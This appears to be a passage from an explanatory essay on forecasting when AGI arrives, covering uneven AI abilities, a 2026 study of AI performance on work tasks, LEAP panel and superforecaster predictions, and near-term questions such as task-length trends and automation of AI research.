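AI is much better at some things than others, which makes it hard to judge how close it is to human level. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which management consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but worse work on a task outside them. Some researchers conclude that asking when AGI will arrive makes no sense, because there is no single ability to track. Sarma and colleagues reply that the question still makes sense if AGI means doing every task as well as human experts. But they accept that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to that point or very far from it, depending on the remaining fields.

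A forecaster could perfectly predict the average year in which AI overtakes professionals in an occupation and still be badly wrong about when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI means AI that outperforms professionals in all of 100 occupations. If AI overtakes them at an even pace over 20 years, the average is year 10, but AGI arrives in year 20. If it overtakes them at an even pace between years 9 and 11, the average is still year 10, but AGI arrives nine years sooner.

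Some evidence suggests that AI's abilities rise together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks. It found broad, steady improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

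This makes average scores a somewhat better guide to text-based work. But Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so they left out much of the work on which AI is likely to lag. They also counted work as successful if it was of "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below outperforming nine out of ten professionals. Even if their projection comes true, AI in 2030 could still be far from AGI as the LEAP panel defines it.

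### Questions that could separate the views

Near-term questions are most useful when people with different timelines expect different answers. The LEAP panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take skilled people eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In May 2026, the longest tasks a model could do at that success rate took skilled people 3.1 hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that length would reach eight hours by about March 2027.

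The experts must therefore expect progress to slow sharply, unless they didn't work out what their figures implied. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which means each doubling would take more than two years. If models pass eight hours in 2027, that will be evidence against the experts' model of progress as well as their date. Otherwise, people who extend the trend to human-level AI will have to explain why models fell short.

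The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that a single system would pass the tournament's four-part test before 2035, so a pass before then would be strong evidence that their timelines were too long. It would be weaker evidence about AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, which is much harder to achieve.

Other questions concern how much AI speeds up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. For scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18%, which is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started at 20%. If so, superforecasters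 would consider rapid acceleration more than twice as likely after such a result.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself, and for the point at which AI does more than half of AI research. They think either should make people with long timelines reconsider. But they warn that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace, so asking how fast progress is going is a better test than asking how much of the work AI does. The companies hold most of the data needed to answer either question.

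The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will provide a test sooner. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives such a system a 60% chance of arriving that year and a sceptic gives it 5%. The odds in favour of the project's view would rise twelvefold if it arrives and fall by a little more than half if it doesn't. A missed forecast would therefore be modest evidence against the project's view, and a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested. Outsiders may also struggle to judge the result, because a company might keep its staff even if it would rather lose them than its AI.

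If AI research is automated, the remaining disagreement will be about how quickly other abilities follow. Some researchers think shortages of computing power, data or new ideas could leave a decade or more between that point and superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues expect much faster progress, so the pace of improvement in the first year or two would already be evidence for one view over the other.
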